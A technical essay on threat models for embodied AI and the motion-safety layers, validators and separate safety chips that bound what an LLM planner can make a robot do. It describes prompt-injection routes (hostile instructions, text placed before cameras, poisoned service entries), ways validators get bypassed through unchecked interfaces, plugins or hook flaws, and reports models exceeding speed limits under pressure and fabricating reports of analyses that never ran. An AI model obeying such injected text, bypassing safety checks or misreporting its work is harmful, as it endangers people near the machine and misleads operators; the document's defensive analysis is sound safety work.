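# Threat models for embodied AI: what a motion-safety layer must withstand, and what it cannot

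## What a motion-safety layer promises, and under which conditions

Embodied AI acts on the physical world through a machine, such as a warehouse vehicle, robot arm, drone or humanoid. A person or another program sets a task, and a planner decides what the machine should do next. The planner may be a language model, ordinary software, or a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and text directly into robot actions. A controller converts the planner's decision into speeds, joint angles or forces, usually many times a second, and sends them to the motors. Sensors measure what happened, and the cycle starts again.

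A motion-safety layer sits between the planner and the motors. It checks each motion command against fixed limits, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance to people, and passes the command, changes it or blocks it. Control engineers call this run time assurance or safety filtering. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller that pursues the task and a separate mechanism that takes that controller's desired command and the machine's current state. The mechanism outputs the actual command, which should stay as close to the desired one as safety allows.

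Their opening example is an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system, which the Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier, detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could act on the aircraft's position and motion alone, without working out that the pilot was unconscious.

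Designs differ in where they place the layer in the chain. A layer that checks the planner's speed requests before they reach the motor controller leaves that controller unchecked. A layer next to the motors covers more of the software but usually has less information about the surroundings.

### Faults, attacks and threat models

Engineers have traditionally treated safety, which deals with random faults and unintended interactions, separately from security, which deals with deliberate hostile action. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of embodied AI, *From bits to atoms*, that safety and security failures often have the same consequences in a robot. An attacker's laser pulse or an unlucky reflection can make a LiDAR (a laser range sensor) give a false reading, and either may lead to a collision.

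A threat model states what needs protection, which faults and attackers the designer assumes, which components the designer trusts and what the analysis leaves out. In *Impact of security on safety*, Karachristou and Clark work through one for a collaborative robot in a welding cell. They draw a diagram of the system, write down the security requirements, and identify the people, assets and entry points. Then they list threats, look for mitigations and check the result. If a mitigation adds a new entry point, such as a camera for recognising the operator's face, they start the process again.

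The list of threats follows STRIDE, a checklist from 1999 whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It covers accidents as well as attacks, with a user who misconfigures the robot by mistake under the same heading as an intruder who modifies its files. It also includes the safety functions as a target, since an attacker can trigger the emergency stop to keep the robot from working.

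*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) applies STRIDE to a robotic ground vehicle that takes its plans from a language model. A nearby server collects the vehicle's sensor data, assembles prompts, sends them to the model in the cloud and turns the returned plans into commands. The paper represents this system as a data-flow diagram, in which boxes stand for programs, data stores and outside parties, and arrows for the data that pass between them. It places one trust boundary around the server and another around the vehicle. A trust boundary marks where data pass from a component that may be faulty or hostile to one that must stay correct, and the paper examines six interfaces where this happens.

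| Interface | What passes | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| User and server | Task instructions, status reports | An instruction worded to override the model's rules |
| Server and cloud language model | Prompts, returned plans | A well-formed plan that demands top speed in a confined space |
| External camera to server | Video | Text placed in view, which the model treats as an instruction |
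| External services and the server or model | Maps, weather, reference entries | A false entry stating that obstacle avoidance is suspended |
| Server and robot, by radio | Commands, telemetry | Altered or replayed commands, jamming |
| Robot and environment | Physical action, sensor readings | False satellite-positioning or LiDAR signals |

Nagaraja and colleagues treat the language model as an "untrusted advisor" whose output may be wrong or unsafe even when nobody has attacked it. They trace three routes from outside the system to dangerous movement: a user types a hostile instruction, someone places hostile text in front of the camera, or an outside service returns poisoned content to the language model while it prepares a plan. All three routes pass through the radio link on which the server sends the robot its movement commands.

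In the modeled architecture, the server may send those commands without checking that the speeds and waypoints are within safe limits. A motion-safety layer on the robot's side of the link would make that check. In the same analysis, a robot with no fail-safe may continue its last action indefinitely if an attacker jams the link.

This is an analysis on paper, and the researchers name a trial on a physical robot as a next step. It assumes that attackers start without privileged access to any computer in the system, and it excludes poisoned training data and compromise of the model's supply chain. It does include an attacker with prolonged physical access who inserts hardware between a camera and the robot's computer.

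### The guarantee

The promise of a motion-safety layer concerns the robot's state, meaning quantities such as its position, its speed and its distance to people. Let x(t) be the state at time t and let S be the safe set, the states that the layer must never let the robot leave. Let u be the sequence of commands that arrives from upstream, with "no command" as one of its possible values. The guarantee then reads:

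If x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ 0, for every possible sequence u.

Mathematicians call a set with this property forward invariant. The safe set is usually smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the constraint because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time. A safety layer therefore has to act before the constraint is violated.

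The guarantee holds only if six conditions do:

1. Every motion command passes through the layer.
2. The layer's code and stored limits are correct, and nobody has altered them.
3. The state estimate, the layer's computed picture of the robot and its surroundings, is within a known error of the truth.
4. The actuators and brakes obey.
5. A safe fallback, such as braking or holding position, exists from every state that the layer permits.
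6. The harm in question can take the form of a limit on motion.

Under these conditions, the cause of a bad command does not matter. The promise covers every possible sequence of commands, including whatever a hallucinating language model requests, a crashed program leaves behind or an upstream intruder sends, so nobody has to list these causes or estimate how likely they are. Hobbs and colleagues state that an assured mechanism keeps the whole system safe "regardless of the chosen primary controller". Engineers therefore need not repeat the safety verification when they replace the planner.

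In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Lui Sha of the University of Illinois explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one that has been verified. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the items instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and would still be correct if a human took the fast program's place.

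It matters whether a bad command comes from a fault or an attacker, because an attacker can look for the worst command the layer permits and send it repeatedly. A random fault usually produces a permitted command that is far from the worst one. A limit that has proved harmless in years of ordinary operation may therefore be too loose against an attacker, because ordinary operation seldom came near it.

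An attacker can also target the conditions the layer's promise depends on. Under aviation rules, a failure is "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours, and engineers reach such figures partly by multiplying the probabilities of independent faults. Suppose a planner issues a dangerous command in one hour out of a thousand, and the layer is not working in one hour out of a million. If the faults are independent, they coincide in about one hour out of a billion. That calculation no longer applies if an attacker can disable the layer and then send the dangerous command, because the two faults are no longer independent.

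### A worked example: stopping distance

A mobile robot drives towards an obstacle. The layer needs to know how much room the robot requires to stop:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay between the decision to brake and the start of braking, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the distance covered while braking. With v = 1.5 m/s, t = 0.1 s and a = 3 m/s², the robot travels 0.15 m before braking starts and 0.375 m while braking, so d = 0.525 m.

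The layer compares d with the free distance ahead. If 0.525 m or less remains at this speed, it brakes regardless of the planner's command. By the same formula, this robot can stop within 0.3 m of free space only if its speed is at most about 1.07 m/s.

Each number in the formula is an assumption about the robot. If worn brakes deliver only half the deceleration, the robot needs 0.9 m to stop. If a busy computer increases the delay to 0.3 s, it needs 0.825 m. If the distance sensor can overstate the gap by up to 0.2 m, the layer has to start braking when the measured gap is 0.725 m. The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still. The robot takes 0.6 s to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1 m/s covers another 0.6 m in that time.

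An attacker who searches for the worst permitted command can turn a small error in the layer's assumptions into a collision. Suppose the robot's true deceleration is 2.8 m/s², slightly below the assumed 3 m/s². A planner that slows down early for comfort will never reveal the difference. If an upstream attacker instead holds the robot at 1.5 m/s until the layer intervenes, the robot will need 0.552 m to stop but have only 0.525 m, so it will hit the obstacle every time, at about 0.4 m/s.

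### Clamps, barriers and switches

The simplest mechanism is a clamp, which replaces any value outside a fixed range with the nearest permitted value. With a limit of 1.5 m/s, a request for 4 m/s becomes 1.5 m/s. The clamp ensures that the outgoing command is within the range, which is enough if excessive speed is the only hazard and the motors execute the command correctly. A fixed clamp cannot keep the robot from hitting a wall, because it does not use the wall's position.

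A clamp whose range depends on the state can do more than one with a fixed range. *Closed-Form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies assembly tasks such as inserting a peg, where the same command may press gently in one situation and too hard in another. Its layer recalculates the permitted range from the controller's current state 15 times a second and clips the command to it. The paper proves that the force the controller applies stays under a set limit, provided the model of the controller is right and some permitted command exists.

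Measurements link that calculated force to the force at the robot's wrist. For a limit of 5 N, Bagci and colleagues used calibration runs to set a margin of 0.784 N, leaving a budget of 4.216 N. In simulation, the robot finished peg insertion within the force limit in 97.6% of attempts. When no permitted command exists, the layer follows a fixed order of priorities and still sends a bounded command, but the force limit then holds only under further conditions.

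A control barrier function gives a general method for keeping a robot inside a safe set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set by a function h of the state, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. For a robot whose motion follows ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, h is a control barrier function if at every state

sup over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u] ≥ −α(h(x))

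The bracketed expression is the rate at which h changes. L_f h is the part that happens by itself, and L_g h·u is the part that the command controls. U is the set of commands the actuators can carry out, and "sup" is the largest value any of them can achieve. The function α is increasing and equals zero at zero. The inequality therefore requires that some available command always keeps h from falling faster than α(h). Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as h approaches zero, so the robot cannot cross the boundary.

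The layer enforces this by solving a small optimisation problem at each step to find, among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the one closest to the planner's. Ames and colleagues report a proof that any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality keeps the robot in the safe set, provided the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary. If noise pushes the robot slightly outside, the same controller drives it back.

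In its simplest form, the optimisation assumes unlimited actuators, but real brakes have limits. One remedy is to build h from a known emergency manoeuvre. For each state, the designer calculates how the robot would move under maximum braking and sets h to the smallest gap along the way. For a robot at distance D from a wall, ignoring the delay, this gives h = D − v²/(2a), which is the same as the stopping-distance check.

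If α(h) = 2h, with v = 1.5 m/s and a = 3 m/s² as before, the inequality still allows the robot to speed up at 2 m from the wall. It requires braking of at least 0.5 m/s² at 1 m and the full 3 m/s² at 0.375 m. The required braking increases gradually, whereas a plain threshold would do nothing until the last moment and then brake hard.

Simplex, an architecture that Sha developed, uses two complete controllers. The sophisticated one normally drives, and a simple, verified one serves as a backup. A monitor hands control to the backup if the next command would take the machine to a state from which the backup could no longer recover. The monitor allows any other command, even an incorrect one. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller of its own and a secondary one with control laws from the older Boeing 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the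 aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Simplex can be proved safe if the designer has established which states the simple controller can recover from and the monitor switches to it in time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes one way to time the switch, in which the monitor computes which states the robot could reach next while the robot is running. The simple controller only has to keep the robot safe and doesn't need to match the other controller's abilities.

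Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compare the drawbacks of the two approaches on mobile robots. Filters that optimise each command need computation at every step and can cause chattering, or rapid switching between corrections. Simplex can be overcautious, because it permits only states from which the designers have shown that the backup recovers. Their design has several backup controllers and chooses among them according to the situation. It stayed safe when they injected faults and when the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate demonstrations.

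### Where the conditions come from

The demand that a small, protected component check everything is older than any of these methods. In 1972, a panel reported to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the panel's report, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The report required the mechanism to be tamper proof, always invoked, and small enough to be completely analyzed and tested.

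The panel wrote with attackers in mind, whereas the designers of commercial systems at the time had assumed a benign environment, so their controls served "to contain accidents or errors". Anderson was also sceptical of security testing by teams of hired attackers, because if such a team finds no way in, the owner still does not know whether the system is secure. Likewise, a thousand harmless test runs of a robot do not establish a claim about every possible command sequence, which is why the proofs matter.

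For a motion-safety layer, "always invoked" means that every motion command must pass through the layer, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. The 1972 report describes a Honeywell computer that didn't meet this condition. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended the check while most of the operating system ran on that user's behalf. Karachristou and Clark note that a person can control a robot's joints through network and USB ports that perform no validation. A layer that filters only the planner's commands would not stop commands sent through those ports.

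The layer's own records will not reveal a bypass either. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) argues that if a harmful effect can occur by an unobserved route, records from the observed route look the same whether or not somebody has used the bypass. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which compares reference monitors with Simplex, treats complete mediation and the absence of alternative paths as assumptions about the deployment. Whoever builds and installs the robot has to make them true.

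The other two requirements, protection from tampering and small size, correspond to the condition that the layer's code and limits are correct and unaltered. The Honeywell operating system failed here too, because nobody could completely analyse its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A modern layer can be far smaller. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes an independent safety system, with a formally verified core, that oversees the unverified software of a mobile robot for nuclear inspection. The system is presented as a proof of concept, and according to the paper, formal verification does not make a complete safety argument.

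Correct code can also enforce the wrong limits. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates written laboratory safety rules into checks on a robot's actions. On rules from sources absent from its training, the best version reproduced the expected condition exactly in only 23.1% of cases. In simulated laboratory work, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8% with its checks, compared with 39.5% with checks from an untrained version. A layer built from these checks still falls well short of a guarantee. Deliberate tampering with stored limits has the same effect as a bad translation, but lets the attacker choose the error.

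The 1972 panel stated what a reference monitor assumes, including the identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. A robot's motion-safety layer also relies on assumptions about the physical world. It calculates from a state estimate, so if an attacker feeds a sensor false signals, correct limits produce wrong decisions. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) addresses a milder problem, ordinary estimation error, by making control barrier functions robust to it. Such methods need a bound on the error, and an attacker has no reason to stay within it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots that run on language models, therefore lists an approved state estimator among the components that must be trustworthy, along with the safety gate and the emergency controller.

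The condition on actuators and brakes is necessary because all the proofs rely on equations for how the machine responds to a command. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees are invalid when the real machine departs significantly from those equations. A damaged motor or a slippery floor can cause such a departure. In a Simplex design, a physical failure may also disable the simple backup controller, because engineers designed it for a healthy machine.

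Designers need a safe fallback because of how they construct the safe set. A wheeled robot can usually brake and stand still, but a drone that cuts its motors falls. Ames and colleagues note that a walking robot can fall dramatically if it misses a foothold by a few centimetres. Halting halfway through a step may therefore be worse than finishing it. The fallback also has to start without help from upstream, so a watchdog timer triggers it when no fresh command or heartbeat signal arrives in time. For the whole architecture, Sha requires that the simple component meet its timing constraints and that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt it.

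The last condition is that the harm can be expressed as a limit on motion. A motion-safety layer cannot prevent harms that don't meet it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes action safety, which covers collisions, joint limits and forces, from decision safety, which concerns whether an action makes sense in its context. A robot that places a soft toy on a hot stove may stay within every speed and force limit, and handing someone a knife may also involve only permitted movements. To catch such cases, a robot needs a plan-level guardrail, which checks the meaning of a plan before it becomes motion commands.

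A plan-level guardrail cannot replace the motion-safety layer. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that a plan can be correct in meaning and still dangerous, because words leave out friction, force and timing. They add that the same action can be safe in one physical state and harmful in another.

Designers can slightly extend what a motion-safety layer catches by tracking more than motion. Yang and colleagues include each container's contents in the state that their checks use, so a check can stop a robot from pouring hydrochloric acid into a vessel of sodium hypochlorite, even though the movement is an ordinary pour. The check works because someone wrote the rule in advance and the system tracks what each vessel contains.

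## ROSClaw: planners that request motion outside the limits

A motion-safety layer that holds for every possible command works no matter how often the planner sends dangerous ones. The operator still needs to know how often this happens, because each rejected command interrupts the robot's work, and a gap in the layer matters more if the planner often sends commands outside the limits. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) counted such commands from four language models that controlled the same robots under the same limits.

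ROSClaw connects OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents, to ROS 2 (the Robot Operating System), a widely used framework for robot software. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools. ROS 2 divides a robot's software into programs called nodes, which exchange messages on named channels called topics. A node can also offer a service, which answers a single request, or an action, which carries out a longer task such as driving to a given point. Parameters hold a node's settings. On the robots in these experiments, publishing a speed to the topic /cmd_vel makes the robot move.

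The language model interacts with the robot through eight tools, which let it publish to a topic, read a topic, call a service, start an action, read a parameter, change a parameter, list the available topics and take a camera picture.

### How the validator handles a request

Suppose the model asks a small wheeled robot to drive at 1.4 m/s. Before any tool call runs, OpenClaw executes a hook, which is extra code attached to a fixed point in a program. ROSClaw's validator runs in this hook. It checks whether the request uses an interface on a list of permitted ones. If the request is a direct speed command, it also checks two bounds:

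‖v‖ ≤ 1.0 m/s and |ω| ≤ 1.5 rad/s

Here v is the requested velocity and ω is the requested turn rate. The topic is on the list, but 1.4 m/s is too fast, so the validator blocks the call before it reaches the robot.

A clamp would have reduced the speed to 1.0 m/s and let the command through. ROSClaw instead rejects the command and returns a structured reason to the model, which can then replan with a permitted speed. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) draws the same distinction between a validator, which must never approve a violation, and a filter, which changes the action as the machine carries it out. Rejection has the advantage of informing the planner that its plan did not go through. After a silent clamp, a model might plan as if the robot had travelled further than it had.

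However, rejecting a command does not stop a robot that is already moving. The models took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds per turn on average, so a robot still carrying out an earlier command at 1.0 m/s travels 1.3 to 2.3 m before the model can respond. In 19% of failed tasks, the model kept sending the same blocked command. The share was 4% for Claude and 31% for Llama 4. ROSClaw could not break this loop automatically, and Cardenas and colleagues plan to add a retry limit that forces a fallback or an emergency stop.

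ROSClaw already has an emergency stop that halts the robot whatever the agent is doing. PlaiPin's *RosClaw*, the project's public code page, lists it among the messages a user can send from a chat app and describes it as bypassing the AI. The message presumably still has to cross the network and the OpenClaw gateway, so it cannot replace a stop button wired to the motors.

ROSClaw also keeps an append-only log. Each entry contains what the model observed, what it requested, the validator's decision and the reason for it, and the outcome. ROSClaw records each request before deciding on it, so the log includes blocked attempts, and the researchers could count them.

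### What the four models requested

The experiments used a wheeled TurtleBot3 Waffle Pi, a four-legged Unitree Go2 Pro and a humanoid Unitree G1. The models, all early-2026 versions, were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On the TurtleBot3, each model attempted each of 40 tasks ten times. Twenty were structured tasks such as driving one metre forward, ten were open-ended, and ten tested safety. The Go2 and G1 ran the same ten safety tasks five times per model.

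| Model | TurtleBot3: prompts with a blocked request | Go2 | G1 | Blocked requests per prompt, TurtleBot3 | Median overspeed, TurtleBot3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% | 0.18 | 1.22 times the limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% | 0.32 | 1.28 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% | 0.78 | 1.44 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% | 1.21 | 1.57 times |

The models ranked in the same order on all three robots, although the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude could be due to chance. Rates were higher on the Go2 and G1. Cardenas and colleagues attribute this to those robots' gait modes and arm services, which give a model more ways to violate the policy.

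Stopping distance grows faster than speed, so even these seemingly modest excesses can add substantially to it. The robot in the earlier stopping-distance example needs 0.27 m to stop from 1.0 m/s and 0.57 m from 1.57 m/s. The models also tended to make further out-of-limit requests after one was blocked. On the TurtleBot3, prompts that led to at least one blocked request led to between two and three on average.

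The safety tasks invited these requests with adversarial prompts, for example to drive at maximum speed or disregard the safety rules. Every model's standing instructions gave the numerical limits and told it to obey them. The rates therefore measure how readily a model gives in to a user who pushes it, and are weak evidence of how often it would exceed the limits by mistake in normal work. The repeated blocked commands appeared in the analysis of failures on structured tasks, which suggests that models also ran into the limits without being prompted to, but the paper gives rates only for the safety tasks.

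Such tests often lack this baseline. In *Proposal*, a thread on the Open Robotics forum about testing safety at the actuators, one contributor asks that every violation rate be reported alongside the rate when the system is not under stress. Otherwise, readers cannot separate the effect of the attack from the system's ordinary behaviour.

Cardenas and colleagues also tested whether telling the model the limits helps. With GPT-5.2 on the TurtleBot3, the rate was 9% when the model could see the limits and 12% when it could not. In ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the rates were 14% and 22%. It is plausible that showing the limits helps, but with 100 prompts in each condition, differences of three and eight prompts could be due to chance. The validator enforced the limits in all four conditions, so the robot's protection did not depend on whether the model could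 see them.

According to the paper, the validator intercepted 100% of out-of-policy actions. However, the researchers counted a request as out of policy only if the validator blocked it, so any request it wrongly allowed would have been left out of the count. The validator's design is better evidence that the speed limit holds, because the validator compares two numbers with two bounds before it lets a speed command through. Even so, Cardenas and colleagues describe the limits as "enforced invariants, not formal safety certificates".

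### Other routes to the motors

A speed limit on /cmd_vel applies only to messages on that topic. A planner with general-purpose tools may have several other ways to move the robot, and ROSClaw's discovery program gives the planner a list of the available interfaces. The robot may accept speed commands on a second topic, or a service may start a built-in movement. The planner may also be able to change a parameter that raises the navigation software's top speed, and an ordinary request to drive somewhere would then move the robot too fast.

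The Go2 has a service of this kind, which runs ready-made actions, including a forward jump and a front flip. *ROS2 Control*, the University of Southampton's guide to using the robot in its laboratory, tells users not to run the flip because it may damage the robot. The guide explains that speed commands go separately through /cmd_vel, where nothing prevents collisions. A validator that checked only the speeds on /cmd_vel would miss a request for the flip.

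Blocking the whole service would also block a mode that locks the joints and can serve as an emergency stop. A good rule for this robot would have to depend on both the service the planner calls and the action it requests.

ROSClaw addresses these routes with its list of permitted interfaces. In the TurtleBot3 experiments, the model could publish speeds to /cmd_vel, read the robot's sensors and send a destination to Nav2, the standard ROS 2 navigation software. The validator refused all service calls and parameter changes. When researchers moved ROSClaw to another robot, they needed only 10 to 15 minutes to update the configuration and the list. The protection depends on the list, so whoever writes it has to know every interface that can move the new robot.

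ROSClaw's speed bound covers only speeds that the model publishes itself. When the model instead sends Nav2 a destination, ROSClaw restricts and logs the request, but Nav2 chooses the speeds along the way. The robot's top speed then depends on how Nav2 and the controllers beneath it are configured.

Other programs on the robot can also issue commands without involving the planner. In *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model*, Moulard, Hortala and colleagues (2019) analysed the TurtleBot 3 and found that any node can publish to any topic unless the owner switches on SROS, the security extension of ROS 2. Without SROS, a faulty joystick program that sends random values can command the motors as easily as the validator can. Any participant on the robot's network can also change node parameters to any value, by accident or on purpose.

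With SROS, the owner can restrict which nodes may publish to /cmd_vel. Moulard and colleagues advise granting that permission only to a small set of trusted nodes. They also warn that writing the permissions file by hand is cumbersome and error-prone, and that a node with stolen credentials can still publish. For a layer like ROSClaw's, the permission would have to be limited to the program that forwards approved commands and any navigation software that has its own limits.

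In *Proposal*, one practitioner reports that most of the real failures they see are "a second door, not a weak door". They give no figures, but their experience fits the ROSClaw design, in which it is easy to compare a speed with a limit but hard to find every interface that can move the robot.

### Rules in code and rules in a prompt

If a model usually obeys its instructions, an operator might write the limits into the prompt instead of using a validator. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *APEXA* at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory. A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays for experiments. APEXA is a language-model agent that mainly analyses the experimental data, but it can also move the motors that position equipment in the beam.

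Five checks run in the server that passes APEXA's commands to the motors:

- the target position must lie within the motor's software limits
- the motor must not have reached a limit switch
- a single move must not cover more than half the motor's range
- the speed must be within bounds
- continuous movement must not last longer than a set time.

The researchers wrote 50 adversarial scenarios, including out-of-range targets, contradictory commands and text telling the model to ignore the limits. They ran each scenario with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, for a total of 200 trials. With the checks in place, no unsafe command got through. When the same rules were only in a safety prompt of about 700 tokens (word fragments), 15 of the 200 trials (7.5%) produced a dangerous command, including at least one from each model.

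Nine of the 15 failures were single moves that were too large, and four were targets outside the permitted range. Only one came from text written to override the rules. Most of the failures therefore look like requests whose numbers the model did not check properly, and a few lines of code can check those numbers reliably.

The motor controller was simulated, so the trials don't show how physical equipment would have responded. The prompt-only figure comes from a single run, and another run could give a somewhat different number. The zero result comes from the code, and Tripathi and colleagues note that it can be reproduced without a language model. Every scenario called for a refusal, so checks that refused every command would have scored just as well. The tests show that the checks block these 50 kinds of request, but not how often they would block legitimate requests.

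*A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, a post by Julio on the Open Robotics forum, presents a validator similar to ROSClaw's. Another developer replied that their own safety check fires in about 4% of harmless runs, and that operators need to know a check's false-alarm rate before relying on it. The same developer had found that rewording an instruction moved a robot's policy outside its safe range in 44 of 50 pairs, although the wording never looked unsafe. Julio answered that the wording makes no difference to the validator because it checks only the proposed action.

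### Mistakes that stay within the limits

The validator also rejects a hallucinated speed of 5 m/s, but it cannot stop an invented command that stays within the limits. When asked to "shake and bake", a colloquial phrase for hurrying up, the four models in the ROSClaw experiments moved the same TurtleBot3 in four different ways. Claude rocked it from side to side and then drove it forward at 0.5 m/s, while Gemini drove it in a spiral. All of these movements were within the limits, but some would have been more dangerous than others on a crowded floor.

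Like a fixed clamp, ROSClaw's basic bounds do not account for walls or people, and *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* warns that a filter blocks only the violations its model can predict. ROSClaw offers an optional guard that uses LiDAR to block forward motion within 0.35 m of an obstacle. If the guard checks the distance only when a request arrives, it will allow a forward command given half a metre from a wall, and at 1.0 m/s the robot will reach the wall in half a second. Cardenas and colleagues leave collision avoidance to dedicated controllers that react within a tenth of a second. The speed check also allows deliberately harmful motion at a permitted speed, which an attacker might plant in a model.

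A model can also be wrong about what has happened. Tripathi and colleagues saw models return complete reports, with tables and file sizes, for analyses that had never run. APEXA now presents a result only if a tool ran. On a robot, a model might similarly report to a technician that an arm has moved clear when the arm never received the command. Motion limits cannot catch this error because nothing moved, so the technician needs a position reading that does not come from the model.

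### What a validator beside the planner leaves exposed

ROSClaw's validator runs inside the same agent software as the planner, so its protection depends on that software calling it every time. NVD's *CVE-2026-53845 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in OpenClaw before version 2026.5.6 that let commands taking one route through the program skip the hooks that should run before a tool call. ROSClaw relies on a hook of this kind, although the entry does not mention ROSClaw. The entry rates the flaw's severity as low, at 2.3 out of 10, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-53845* (2026) gives it 4.3 under an older scoring system. Neither score reflects that the skipped check might be a robot's speed limit.

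GitLab adds that OpenClaw still trusts installed plugins unless a separate barrier restricts them. A faulty or malicious plugin may therefore be able to bypass ROSClaw's validator and access the same robot connection.

The validator may also crash. *AuthGuard-R* requires that every command pass through the validator before reaching the motors, and that a controller never execute the model's raw command because the validator has failed. Killing the validator while the robot is moving would show whether the robot stops, but the reported ROSClaw trials do not include this test. Some designs, such as the driver-assistance system openpilot, reduce the dependence on shared software by enforcing the limits on a separate chip.

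Motors can also move without a command. In July 2006, at the Advanced Photon Source, eight motors on one controller board ran past their limit switches and into their mechanical stops. *Motion control failure at APS* (Sluiter, 2006) traced the cause to the board. After a fault, its watchdog reset it repeatedly, and each reset moved every motor one step, at about four steps a second, until someone switched off the power. The X-ray beam punctured a vacuum component, and the facility lost three days of experiments. Hundreds of these boards had run there for years without a report of this failure.

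The control software relied on the same board to stop the motors at the limit switches. Checks like APEXA's would have made no difference, because no program had commanded the motors to move. APS now describes a separate layer of protection in its *Beamline Equipment Protection System (BLEPS)*. An industrial controller monitors temperature, cooling water and vacuum, and closes the shutters that block the beam if a reading crosses its fault threshold. The shutters stay closed until staff have checked the cause.

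## openpilot and Sentinel: when the planner crashes or is misconfigured

A safety check that shares a computer with the planner can freeze or crash along with it. Some designers therefore put the motion-safety layer on a separate microcontroller, a small computer that runs one program, and place it between the planner's computer and the actuators. openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, works this way in cars on public roads, and Sentinel, a single engineer's prototype, does so on a laboratory bench.

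openpilot steers, accelerates and brakes an ordinary car while its driver supervises. comma.ai had about 20,000 users in July 2025, according to its release note *openpilot 0.10*. That release retired many of the hand-tuned path calculations of earlier versions. With *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai moved to a planner that relies solely on neural networks and learned to drive in a simulator that is itself a neural network.

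The safety code runs on a microcontroller board called the panda (*Welcome to panda*, comma.ai). A car's computers exchange messages over shared wiring called the CAN bus. openpilot's main device writes messages that request steering or acceleration, and the panda either puts them on the bus or blocks them. In an older blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai tells users that they may change the neural networks, the tuning and even the sensors, because the system's functional safety does not depend on them, but that they must not change the panda's code or the driver monitoring.

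### What openpilot's safety code promises

*Safety*, comma.ai's current documentation, sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. The car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely. Neither requires the car to stay in its lane or avoid the vehicle ahead. The planner attempts both, and the driver has to step in when it fails.

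For the first requirement, the panda keeps a variable called controls_allowed. It becomes true when the driver switches on the car's cruise control, and false when the driver cancels it or presses the brake. While it is false, the panda blocks openpilot's control commands. A planner stuck in a loop therefore cannot regain control by repeating its last request after the driver has braked. If the driver presses the accelerator, the panda blocks openpilot's acceleration and braking until the driver lets go. comma.ai also wants drivers to be able to overcome the steering with less than 3 newton-metres of extra torque, or about 16 newtons at the rim of a typical steering wheel.

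The panda reads the driver's actions from the car's own messages, so it depends on those messages being right. For Fords, comma.ai's tests cover the checksum, counter and quality flag on the speed and turn-rate messages. These three fields help expose corrupted and repeated readings.

For the second requirement, comma.ai follows two international standards for driver assistance. Under its steering limits, a completely wrong command needs 0.9 seconds at full strength to move the car 1 metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration is constant, the deviation grows with the square of the time:

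y = 1 m × (t / 0.9 s)²

A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side, so it reaches the line after about 0.83 seconds. After 1.5 seconds it is 2.8 m off course and entirely in the next lane. The limit gives an attentive driver a short time to correct the steering but does little for one looking at a phone, which is why openpilot also watches the driver with a camera.

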